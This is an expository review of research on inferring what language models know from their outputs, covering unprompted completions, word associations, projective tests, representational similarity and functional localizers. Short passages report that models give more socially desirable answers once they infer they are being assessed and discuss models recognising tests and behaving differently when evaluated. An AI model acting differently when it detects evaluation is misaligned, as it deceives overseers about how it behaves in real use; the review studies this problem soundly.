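To compare two models, Kwon and Zou used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If P and Q are the topic distributions of two models and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

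JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)],

where the sums run over all topics t. It is easy to misread this scale. Suppose one model writes about programming in 50% of its completions and another in 25%, and treat everything else as a single topic. The divergence is only 0.05, although one model writes about programming twice as often as the other.

### What models write about when nobody gives them a topic

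The completions covered a wide range of subjects, from cooking to archaeology, but the four families differed clearly:

| Family | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

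Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%, and it also wrote a lot about psychology and philosophy. Qwen produced a distinctive cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek's most common programming subcategory was Fortran, a language from the 1950s.

Claude rated the difficulty using a rubric that places all competition problems in the "expert" tier. GPT-OSS often wrote about algorithm puzzles like those in programming contests, which probably explains part of its high score. Gemini's ratings also put GPT-OSS ahead, but by less.

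The openings suggest a type of text, even though they name no topic. "This study analyzes" sounds like the start of a research abstract, and the expository openings led to more medicine and biology. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top under the conversational, chain-of-thought and punctuation openings. The percentages in the table are averages over one mix of styles, so a different mix would change them.

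Kwon and Zou checked whether the individual openings mattered by repeatedly splitting the 36 into two random halves. The divergence between halves averaged 0.064, which is small compared with the differences between families. But each half contained three openings of every style, so the check is weak evidence on whether the choice of styles mattered. It does give a baseline for comparing individual models. For the GPT-OSS family, switching from one half of the openings to the other changed the topics about as much (a divergence of 0.075) as switching from the 20-billion-parameter model to the 120-billion-parameter one (0.06).

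A simple classifier could also identify a model's family from a single completion. It was right 80.4% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing Qwen, the largest group. It identified the exact model 49.6% of the time, and most of its errors were between models that differed only in size.

Training data is the obvious explanation for these differences. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on many exam questions. That is plausible, but they could not check it, and it does not identify which stage of training was responsible. None of the 16 models is a base model, and their later training was mostly on text with chat markers. The completions therefore show what each model does by default with an unusual input, an opening without those markers. Running the same openings on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would help separate the effects of pretraining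 and later training.

### Text that gets stuck

Researchers usually discard repetitive text, but Kwon and Zou found that it also differs between model families. It appeared in 6.8% of all completions, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. GPT-OSS mostly repeated bits of formatting, such as empty code blocks. Qwen's repeated phrases were longer, averaging 250 characters, and 9% of its repetitive texts contained Chinese. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in over a quarter of the repetitive texts from both Qwen and GPT-OSS, but in only 0.6% of those from DeepSeek. These phrases are typical of chatbot replies, so chat training seems to affect what models write even without the chat template.

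Some of the repeated text may come directly from the training data. One DeepSeek completion repeated a mathematics question and its solution in a file format for storing chats, with the question labelled "human" and the answer labelled "gpt". The completion alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek memorised a training example containing an answer from another company's model, or learned the format and made up the content. Links are easier to check. Most of the social media links in the repetitive text did not work, but one Llama completion contained Facebook and Instagram addresses that worked in January 2026. A working address for a real account is much better evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to produce one by chance.

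### The chat template and the sameness of answers

Adding the chat template changes the results greatly. When given "Let's think step by step." as a user's message, the models often replied with a short question, such as what the user would like to think through. Their further training had taught them to find out what a user wants, and the template signals that there is a user.

The template also affects how similar different models seem. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that models from different developers converge on the same ideas when answering open-ended requests. Kwon and Zou repeated one of their experiments, in which 14 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, and the answers were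 much more spread out when mapped by meaning.

Part of that spread may come from a mixture of different kinds of text rather than from imagination. Without a template, "Write a metaphor about time." is just a line of text, which a model could continue with a metaphor, a second exercise or a lesson plan. That mixture would look diverse on the map even if the metaphors were similar. Counting only the metaphors would give a fairer comparison. The examples suggest that the metaphors did become more varied, but Kwon and Zou do not report by how much.

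Neither condition should be treated as the model's real behaviour. Chatbot users see text produced with a template, so the finding that answers converge is the one that matters for the effect of these models on, say, student essays. The condition without a template is better for telling model families apart and for finding traces of training data.

### Frequent topics and competence

Kwon and Zou warn against judging what a model is good at by what it writes about most, using law as their example. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its completions, the lowest share of any model family, yet they say its performance on legal tests is not necessarily worse. They give no scores to support this, and the only source they cite is a legal benchmark from 2023, two years before OpenAI released GPT-OSS. So the example shows that a model could write little about law and still do well on legal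 tests, but not that GPT-OSS does.

The general point still holds, because open-ended sampling estimates P(law | neutral opening), the probability that the model brings up law unprompted, while a legal test estimates P(correct answer | legal question). A model may rarely bring up law and still answer legal questions well. The difficulty ratings have the same limitation, since a model that usually writes beginners' Python may be able to write much harder programs on request. To study how the two measurements are related, researchers would need to give all 16 models the same tests in many subjects and correlate the scores with how often each subject comes up.

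### Free association

A less open task is to give the model a single word and ask for the first words it associates with that word. Psychologists have used this task, called free association, since the 19th century to study how people organise their knowledge of words. The largest English collection, the Small World of Words, contains 100 people's responses to each of about 12,000 cue words. Unlike free text, the model's associations need little labelling and can be compared directly with people's.

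In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) collected a matching dataset from versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. Their prompt asked for three words and gave one example, the cue "sea" with the response "water, beach, sun". They ran it 100 times for each cue, which produced more than 3 million responses per model. Some were nonsense, including Mistral's frequent replies of "input" or "output", words that also appeared in the instructions.

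They then built a network for each model and for people by linking each cue to its responses. After removing rare links and words missing from a dictionary, they compared the networks on the words they shared. Between 69% and 84% of the links in the human network were missing from each model's network. Even so, the networks gave similar results in a simulation of priming, in which the researchers activated one word and let the activation spread along the links. Related words such as "doctor" and "nurse" activated each other more than unrelated ones. Higher activation also went with shorter reaction times from an earlier experiment in which people had to recognise the same words, with correlations of −0.63 for the human network and −0.61 to −0.66 for the models. This shows that the models' responses contain information about how people relate words. Because the reaction times came from people,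 the simulation does not show that anything similar happens inside a model. Testing that would require experiments on hidden states.

The same simulation also measured gender stereotypes, by testing whether words such as "woman" activated adjectives such as "gentle" more than words such as "man" did. All four networks showed stereotypes, but their strength varied. For adjectives associated with women, the effect size was 0.69 for people, 0.67 for Haiku, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.15 for Llama 3. For adjectives associated with men, the effect was slightly larger for Llama 3 than for people, and smallest for Mistral. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) reports a related study by Lavorati and colleagues, who looked at the responses themselves. They found that Mistral's responses to "woman" included makeup, hair and fashion, while its responses to "man" included job, career and computer.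 This doesn't contradict the simulation, because a model can give stereotyped responses to two important words and still have weak stereotypes across its whole network.

### Are the associations as varied as people's?

Abramski and colleagues found 116,640 different responses from people, 105,367 from Llama 3 and only 15,275 from Haiku. But these totals cover all cues, and the researchers did not report the temperature, which strongly affects variety. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) repeated the procedure with 490 cues, three models and four temperatures, and counted the different first responses to each cue.

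They also measured how typical the responses were. Let s(c, r) be the share of people who gave response r to cue c. The typicality of that response is

(s(c, r) − mean of s for the cue) / standard deviation of s for the cue,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the different responses that people gave. A score of 0 means that a response is about as common as the average human response to that cue. Averaging over all 100 runs gives a model's score for the cue.

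| Respondent | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Average typicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No model matched people in both the variety and the typicality of its responses. Mistral at temperature 2 gave almost as many different responses as people, but its responses were much less typical. Qwen gave the most typical responses and hardly varied them. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", as did Qwen in all 100 runs at temperature 1. Rodriguez and colleagues describe Qwen as a single prototypical person and suggest that its greater size is the reason. Because they tested only one model per developer, however, they cannot separate the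 effect of size from differences in training. They also cite 2025 work by Bei Xiao and others, in which two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, gave less varied responses than people did.

Qwen's result is a concern for anyone who wants a model to simulate a population, but it doesn't show that Qwen's associations differ from those of an individual. A hundred people differ in age, memories and home town, while a hundred runs use the same model with different random draws. We don't know how varied one person's first associations would be, because nobody can ask for them 100 times without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

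Models also seem to miss some of the odder associations that people make. Vintar and Javoršek compared the responses of people and three models to 40 emotional words in Slovenian. One person responded to the word for "truth" with "no diaper", which rhymes with it in Slovenian. Others gave song titles and private references, while the models mostly produced near-synonyms. Overlap with the human responses ranged from 14% for a Slovenian model to 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but even two groups of people rarely overlap by more than 40%. The models overlapped with each other by only 12.5% to 17.5%, so the convergence that Jiang and colleagues found does not extend to every open-ended task.

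The models also exaggerated negative emotion. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses to negative words averaged 0.37 and the models' 0.25 to 0.29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is because models almost never respond with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", while people often do. They admit that 40 words are too few to generalise from, and they judged the originality of the responses themselves. They avoided asking for creative responses, so the results show what the models do by default rather than how original they can be.

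### Stories, inkblots and unfinished sentences

Projective tests go further and try to infer something about the respondent. The person describes an inkblot, tells a story about an ambiguous picture or finishes a sentence such as "When a promise is broken...". In theory, the responses reveal feelings and conflicts that people would not or could not report directly, though psychologists have long argued about whether this works. Such tests are appealing for research on models because the standard questionnaires are probably in the training data, and models can identify which answers look good. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had received enough questions to infer that they were being assessed.

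*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) showed 15 models seven pictures from the Thematic Apperception Test, a storytelling test from the 1930s. Each model wrote 63 stories, three for each picture under each of three wordings of the instructions. Other models scored the stories on eight scales, a method the researchers had first checked against expert ratings of 90 human stories. The storytelling models did well on understanding relationships between people and poorly on handling aggression. Larger and newer models generally scored higher.

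Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have scored low on aggression because they avoided the subject. A high score requires the story to deal openly with hostility, and a model may steer away from that if it recognises a psychological test. Developers also train chatbots to be careful with violent content. Some of the scoring models refused to rate two of the human stories, which involved physical intimacy and possible violence. The scores therefore describe the stories well enough, but we can't tell from them whether the models have trouble understanding aggression or just avoid writing about it.

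Using the original pictures also brings back the problem of familiar tests. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating new pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences. The researchers gave models written personas, including 15 characters from anime and 15 people with known levels of depression and suicidal thinking. One model interpreted the responses and assigned a level. The researchers repeated the tests with the persona in a job interview and in a confidential counselling session to see how easily the results shifted.

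With a standard questionnaire on suicidal thinking, 88% of the answers that changed in the counselling session moved towards better mental health, despite instructions to answer honestly. The projective test showed no such consistent shift, which Wang and colleagues count as a major advantage. But its results were barely consistent with those from the neutral condition. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.79 for the questionnaires on depression and suicidal thinking, while all twelve values for the projective test lay between −0.42 and 0.05. Nearly random results would not shift consistently in any direction, so the lack of a shift is hardly an advantage.

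The measure of bias is also unreliable for so few personas. If n↑ results rise and n↓ fall, it is

max(n↑, n↓) / (n↑ + n↓),

so 0.5 means no preferred direction and 1 means that every change went the same way. If ten of the 15 personas change level at random, the average value is already 0.62. Many of the projective test's scores are close to that.

The projective test was not very accurate either. It identified the right level of depression for 3 to 6 of the 15 personas, depending on which model scored the responses. The questionnaire identified it for 2, while choosing at random among the four levels would get almost 4 right on average. The measured effect of a long, supportive counselling conversation also depended on the scorer. After the conversation, one scoring model's depression ratings fell by 0.80 of a level on average, while the other two models' ratings of the same responses changed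 by 0.07 and 0.00.

*GenPT* has known right answers because the researchers wrote the persona's condition into the prompt, so it measures how well a story reflects an assigned role. When a model answers as itself, there is no right answer to check against. Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, had 29 models complete 20 sentences without a persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the completions using the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory that adults progress from relying on other people's expectations (stage 3) to relying on their own values (stage 4) and then to weighing several value systems at once (stage 5). The most capable models averaged 3.97 and smaller, faster ones 3.55, and newer models tended to score higher.

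No human rated these completions, which matters because models and people can rate the same text differently. When Xiao and colleagues tested the ratings on sentences that Gemini had written to represent particular stages, three models identified the intended stage every time, while trained human raters did so 65% of the time. On sentences by real people, the models' ratings matched the human consensus only 46% of the time, and the human raters often disagreed with each other. Models may be responding to features of model-written text that people don't see as signs of maturity. The researchers concede that scores also vary with verbal ability, which could explain why newer models do better. They do not claim that models have developmental stages or that the ratings measure a stable property of a model.

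## How much of a model's internal organisation can be inferred from its answers?

No answer, including a completion that sounds mature, shows how the model produced it. Answers can rule out some explanations of how a model works, but they can never narrow the possibilities down to one. How many they rule out depends a great deal on the questions.

### Two ways to add

Suppose one program adds two numbers by looking up their sum in a table that covers every pair from 0 to 99, and another adds column by column and carries. The programs agree on all 10,000 pairs, but only the second can answer "120 + 5", which isn't in the table. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) notes that most theorists regard a system that looks up all its replies as computationally different from one that works them out, even if the replies match.

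We can replace the table with a program that starts at the first number and counts up by the second, one step at a time. This program and the column adder both give the right sum for every pair of numbers, so we can't tell them apart by comparing their sums. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that, because of it, a close match between a model's answers and a person's can overstate how similar the underlying processes are.

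Two networks' answers reveal more about their internal differences when they disagree than when they agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that if two networks give different outputs, their hidden states must differ somewhere, unless the difference arises only in the final layer. Matching outputs may only mean that the test was easy.

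Researchers can narrow the candidates further by looking at more than correct answers:

- Errors can differ between methods. A column adder that forgets to carry is out by exactly 10 or 100, a counting program that slips is out by 1, and a corrupted table entry could contain anything.
- Methods can generalise differently. The column adder handles numbers of any length, while the table stops at 99.
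- New learning can transfer differently. If someone teaches the column adder that 7 + 8 = 16, it will also get 27 + 38 wrong. The same change to the table affects only one entry.
- Some methods take longer on certain problems. Counting slows down as the second number grows, while column addition slows down with the number of digits.

The cipher experiments with GPT-4 used errors as evidence, since memorisation, step-by-step slips and a bias towards likely text would each lead to different errors. *Distributional signatures of computation* (2026) uses timing to compare people with three models of visual search, the task of finding a target among distractors. The models and the people showed broadly similar scaling, but the full distribution of computation times distinguished the models. Timing is less useful for a single token from a language model, because a standard transformer passes every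 token through the same layers. The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering is a closer counterpart to these computation times.

### Same answers, different networks

None of this helps if two systems also make the same errors equally often. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. One is a network of four noisy units with feedback between them, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only forwards. For every input, both have exactly the same probability of each output at the moment they respond.

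Let D be the average amount of evidence that one trial provides for the true system over its rival. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about

ln(20) / D

trials. For inputs and outputs alone, D is 0, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single unit inside the network was enough after about 17 trials, which makes D about 0.18. Recording all four units took about four trials.

He and colleagues designed that pair to be indistinguishable, but ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike and differ internally. They trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then used activation patching to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network. The set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

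Six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small showed something similar. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a gift to" with the recipient's name. All six were 98.9–99.8% accurate. The original GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five versions that differed from each other only in their random seed needed two. Under a stricter threshold, some of those five needed three. These counts show that the models arrange the computation differently, but two heads and three heads could still carry out the same algorithm.

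### Comparing tables of similarities

Answers may still reveal something less specific than a mechanism, such as which words a model treats as similar. Researchers can test this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. A hidden state might consist of 4,096 numbers and a set of answers of a few hundred word counts, with no correspondence between the individual numbers. RSA therefore measures how similar the items are to each other in the hidden states, does the same for the answers, and correlates the two tables of similarities.

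For example, suppose a model gives ten associations to each of three words:

| Cue | "pet" | "fur" | "road" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| cat | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for counts runs from 0 (no responses in common) to 1 (the same responses in the same proportions):

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

For "dog" and "cat", this is (6×5 + 3×5 + 1×0) / (√46 × √50) = 0.94. The next table adds invented similarities for the model's hidden states and for a system that compares words by spelling:

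| Pair | Associations | Hidden states | Spelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog–cat | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| dog–car | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cat–car | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The associations and the hidden states correlate at 0.98, so they organise the three words in much the same way. The hidden states and spelling correlate at −0.76. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 5,000 words provide about 12.5 million pairs.

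Nothing guarantees a high correlation, even when a network performs its task perfectly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this for a simple network that computes its output as

y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₁x is the hidden state. Take any invertible matrix Q, change W₁ to QW₁, and change W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but the hidden state is now QW₁x. If Q stretches the space, the similarities between items change too. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that gave perfect answers while the hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

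A network has less freedom in how it arranges its hidden states if it must solve the task with the smallest possible weights or keep working when noise disturbs them. Neither noise in the inputs nor a requirement to perform well on new data has this effect. Developers often penalise large weights during training, so the hidden states of real models may be less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests. Simulations by Braun and colleagues supported their results in nonlinear networks, but their proofs do not cover transformers.

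How much a model's answers reveal about its internal organisation also depends on the task. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can discard the difference between dogs and cats, whereas one that has to reconstruct its whole input can't discard anything. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues formally that the more detail a task requires, the more a match in performance implies a match in representation. Researchers who want to infer hidden states from answers should therefore set tasks that require many fine distinctions.

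### What 17.5 million trials revealed about hidden states

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested how well this works in practice. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns. Each model did two tasks:

- In forced choice, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most similar or closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 words into 313 sets, so the model considered every other word exactly once. This took 12.5 million trials across the eight models.
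- In free association, the model saw only the cue and wrote the first five words that came to mind. The researchers ran this 126 times per cue, which took another 5 million trials.

Both tasks produced about 630 responses per cue. Schiekiera and colleagues gave less weight to words that were common responses whatever the cue, then calculated the similarity of each pair of cues from the responses. They also calculated it from the hidden states at each layer. They obtained these by placing each noun in four contexts: the instructions for each of the two tasks, the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and a set of 50 ordinary sentences, across which they averaged the hidden states.

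They needed baselines because any reasonable measure of word meaning will put "dog" near "cat". One baseline was FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Another was BERT, a language model from 2018. The strongest was a consensus of the other seven models' hidden states. These are the correlations with a model's own hidden-state similarities, averaged over models, layers and contexts:

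| Source of the similarities | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Consensus of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Free association did slightly worse than FastText, which contains no information about the model. Forced choice did much better. The researchers say that it recovered about 58% of the consensus's alignment, but this is a ratio of correlations. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance explained, which was about a third as large for forced choice (0.18) as for the consensus (0.55).

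The correlation also depended on the layer and the context, so a model has no single internal map of word meanings for its answers to match. In the three contexts that focused on the word itself, hidden states matched forced choice best about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% for ordinary sentences. Ordinary sentences also gave a lower correlation in the early and middle layers (0.31 instead of 0.47), probably because averaging over sentences mixes different senses of a word. Averaged over layers, the correlation ranged from 0.55 for Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5 with ordinary sentences.

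Schiekiera and colleagues then checked whether adding a model's answers to the baselines improved predictions of hidden-state similarity. They fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the words and tested it on pairs drawn from the other 20%, so none of the test words appeared in the training data. The three baselines together explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding both forced choice and free association raised this to 58.7%. The paper also gives separate gains of 2.2 points for forced choice and 0.2 for free association, which don't quite match that total. Some gains were larger, and the gain for Gemma 2 with ordinary sentences reached 15.9 points.

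If a commercial model resembles the eight tested here, researchers without access to its internals could predict its hidden states better from the hidden states of open models than from its own answers.

The answers also carry information about which model gave them. A classifier that received a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time. With free association it was right 58.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Some of the differences between the models' answers may come from answering habits, such as a preference for candidates early in the list, rather than from how the models represent words.

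### Why did forced choice do better?

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the density of the data. In forced choice, each cue ends up with about 626 chosen words out of 4,999. Even if the choices were random, two cues would share about

626 × 626 / 4,999 ≈ 78

words. In free association, the 630 responses to a cue contained only about 22 different words on average, out of roughly 18,600 that each model used in total. Two random sets of that size would share about

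22 × 22 / 18,600 ≈ 0.03

words. Real associations overlap more than random ones, but many pairs of cues will still have almost nothing in common. The data then cannot show whether "dog" is closer to "car" or to "democracy".

Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers compressed the free-association data into fewer dimensions, which merges related responses, the match with hidden states improved. The same step made little difference to forced choice. The researchers also checked how many of the words closest to a cue in the hidden states each method identified. Of the five closest words, forced choice identified 20% and free association 18%. When the comparison was widened to the 200 closest, forced choice rose to 29%, while free association never exceeded 18%. Free association is therefore almost as good as forced choice at finding the words most closely related to a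 cue, but worse at finding weakly related ones.

Density may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks differed in other ways. Forced choice asked for similar or related words, while free association asked for whatever came to mind first. For example, "leash" is a strong association for "dog", even though a leash is not much like a dog. Most forced-choice answers were also the model's single most probable output, whereas the free associations were random samples at a temperature of 0.7. Asking for similar words in the open-ended task, or for first associations in the forced-choice task, would help separate these explanations.

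A large sample of open-ended answers can still contain little information about how a model relates one thing to another. Free text is even less constrained than a list of five associated words, and if a model never mentions two topics together, we learn almost nothing about how close they are in its hidden states. It is better to use open-ended completions to find which relationships to ask about, then forced comparisons to measure them. Neither method shows that the model uses similarities between its hidden states to choose its answers. To test that, researchers would have to change the hidden states and check whether the choices change as predicted, as Schiekiera and colleagues suggest.

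### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Actions can also reveal some internal properties much better than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) had Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text adventure. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Other networks then predicted both from records of the games, including the situations, the character's actions and the questions it asked. Their predictions were correct 98–100% of the time for motivation but only 34.0% of the time for belief system, compared with 11% for guessing.

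Starace and Soule also measured this in bits, using the mutual information between the true label Y and the predicted label Ŷ:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the prediction, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains after it. Four equally common motivations have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, and the predictions removed 1.95 of those bits. For the nine belief systems, the predictions removed 0.52 of 3.17 bits.

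Their explanation is that a character who always takes the gold probably wants wealth, while one who helps a stranger may be acting out of compassion, following a rule or trying to keep a balance. They connect this to Ng and Russell's 2000 proof that infinitely many sets of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the trivial case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal.

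The explanation is reasonable, but the game's design made motivations easy to identify. A wealth-seeking character earned the maximum score for staying in role by taking a heavy golden idol, while a speed-seeking character earned it by leaving the idol behind. The researchers also discarded games in which the character scored below 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its role. By contrast, neighbouring belief systems sometimes had identical scores for the same action, so they may have been harder to identify partly because their labels predict the same behaviour. The scoring could also be odd, as when a "chaotic evil" character earned 0.9 for consistency by reporting a prison warden's abuse to the authorities.

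The results also depended on the model playing the game. When Starace and Soule applied the same classifiers to games played by three other models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for belief systems. They did not retrain the classifiers, so the information may still have been there in a different form.

Most importantly, the prompt assigned every motivation and belief system as a role, so the study doesn't measure any goals or beliefs that Llama has without such a prompt. The study shows that observers can identify a property when it leads to different choices in the situations they observe, and that a large amount of data is a poor substitute for such situations. It doesn't show that goals are generally easier to infer than values.

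### Questions the model has already seen

If a test item was in the training data, which is called contamination, the model may have memorised the answer. This can make an algorithm hard to distinguish from a lookup table. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. Developers struggle to keep tests out because they train models on so much text from the web.

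To test for memorisation, researchers usually write new items with the same structure, for example by changing the names and numbers in a problem. A sharp fall in accuracy then suggests that the model had memorised the originals. However, the new items must otherwise be as difficult as the old ones. GPT-4 was worse at ciphers when the answer was an improbable sentence, so a new item with a less natural answer could lower its score even if it had never memorised the old one.

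Contamination is a smaller problem for the forced-choice experiment, because the shuffled sets of 16 candidates almost certainly never appeared in training text. The models may well have seen published lists of word associations, but the researchers compared each model's answers with its own hidden states, and that comparison is meaningful wherever the associations came from.

### Models that recognise a test

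New questions do not help if the model recognises that it is taking a test and behaves differently as a result. Barez and colleagues count this among the main limits of behavioural evaluation, partly because the outputs often contain no sign of it. Suppose a model's answer depends on both the question and the setting:

answer = f(question, setting)

A test only samples a model's answers in the test setting. The results also apply to ordinary use if the setting doesn't affect the answers. If it does, more test questions, however many, will not show how the model answers elsewhere.

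Exam questions and casual messages normally have different continuations, so a model that has learned to predict text could respond differently to them without any intention to deceive. Researchers can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare answers across settings, but they can only vary the cues they have thought of. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any finite set of behavioural tests will fail to distinguish between several hypotheses about a model. Recording internal activity can rule out some of them, provided those hypotheses involve different internal computations.

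### When only a chat window is available

For many leading models, outside researchers cannot record activations or patch them to test an explanation. If they only have a chat interface, they also have to estimate token probabilities from repeated samples. The chat template is always present, often with a system prompt they can't see, and either could be responsible for a result.

Researchers can still use forced choice on closed models, as Schiekiera and colleagues suggest. Running almost 1.6 million trials per model for 5,000 words is demanding, though a smaller vocabulary would need far fewer, but interpreting the results is harder. Among the open models, the correlation between forced choice and hidden states ranged from 0.08 to 0.55, depending on the model and context. Without access to a closed model's hidden states, nobody can check whether its correlation falls within that range,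 or where.

A chat window is also better for showing that a model can do something than for showing that it can't, because when one prompt fails, another might succeed. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) warns that a single conversation can rarely settle a claim about an underlying ability. It suggests using behavioural experiments to chart what a model can and cannot do, then studying the model's internal states to find the mechanisms responsible. The second step requires access to those internal states, which a chat window doesn't provide.

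## Can contrasting prompts and artificial lesions locate the parts that do a job?

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for the units responsible for an ability using a method borrowed from brain imaging. They compare the model's activity on prompts that require the ability and prompts that don't, and select the units that respond more to the first set. Then they switch those units off, creating an artificial lesion, and check whether the model loses the ability. For language, such lesions do a lot of damage, although there is more than one possible explanation for this. The results for reasoning and social understanding have been much weaker.

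### Localizers in the brain

Neuroscientists call this kind of contrast a functional localizer. To find the language areas in someone's brain, they use fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In the scanner, the person reads sentences such as "The dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of invented words such as "Lut ree umly lond e wam goving hom". Both require recognising letters, but only the sentences have ordinary grammar and meaning. Subtracting the response to the invented words from the response to the sentences cancels most of the activity from seeing letters.

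Researchers run the localizer on each participant because the exact location of language areas varies from person to person. These areas are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and respond little to music or arithmetic. A scan can't show that an area is necessary for language, but the effects of brain damage can. People with injuries confined to these areas have serious trouble with language, a condition called aphasia, but their arithmetic, reasoning and ability to work out what others believe remain largely intact.

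### The same contrast in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same materials: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, all cut to at most 12 tokens so that the lengths matched. The researchers recorded every unit in the hidden state after each layer. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in total.

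For each unit, they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both conditions vary equally:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes for sentences and invented words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 0.62 for sentences and 0.50 for invented words, with 240 stimuli and a standard deviation of 0.24 in each condition. The denominator is √(0.24²/240 + 0.24²/240) = 0.0219, so t = 0.12 / 0.0219 = 5.5. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance in a single unit.

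AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked all the units by t and called the top 1% the model's language network, which is 1,310 units in Llama 3 8B. This procedure always produces a "network", because there is always a top 1%. Even if no unit distinguished sentences from invented words, about 1,310 would have a t-value above 2.3 by chance. The selected units therefore need further tests.

One test used four kinds of new stimuli: sentences, scrambled real words, sentences with invented content words, and scrambled invented words. Human language areas respond most to the sentences and least to the scrambled invented words, with the other two in between. The selected units showed a similar pattern, while randomly chosen units did not. The original contrast could also have selected units that only detect familiar words, because it also separates familiar strings of letters from unfamiliar ones, which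 a tokenizer breaks into more pieces. Such units would respond as strongly to scrambled real words as to sentences.

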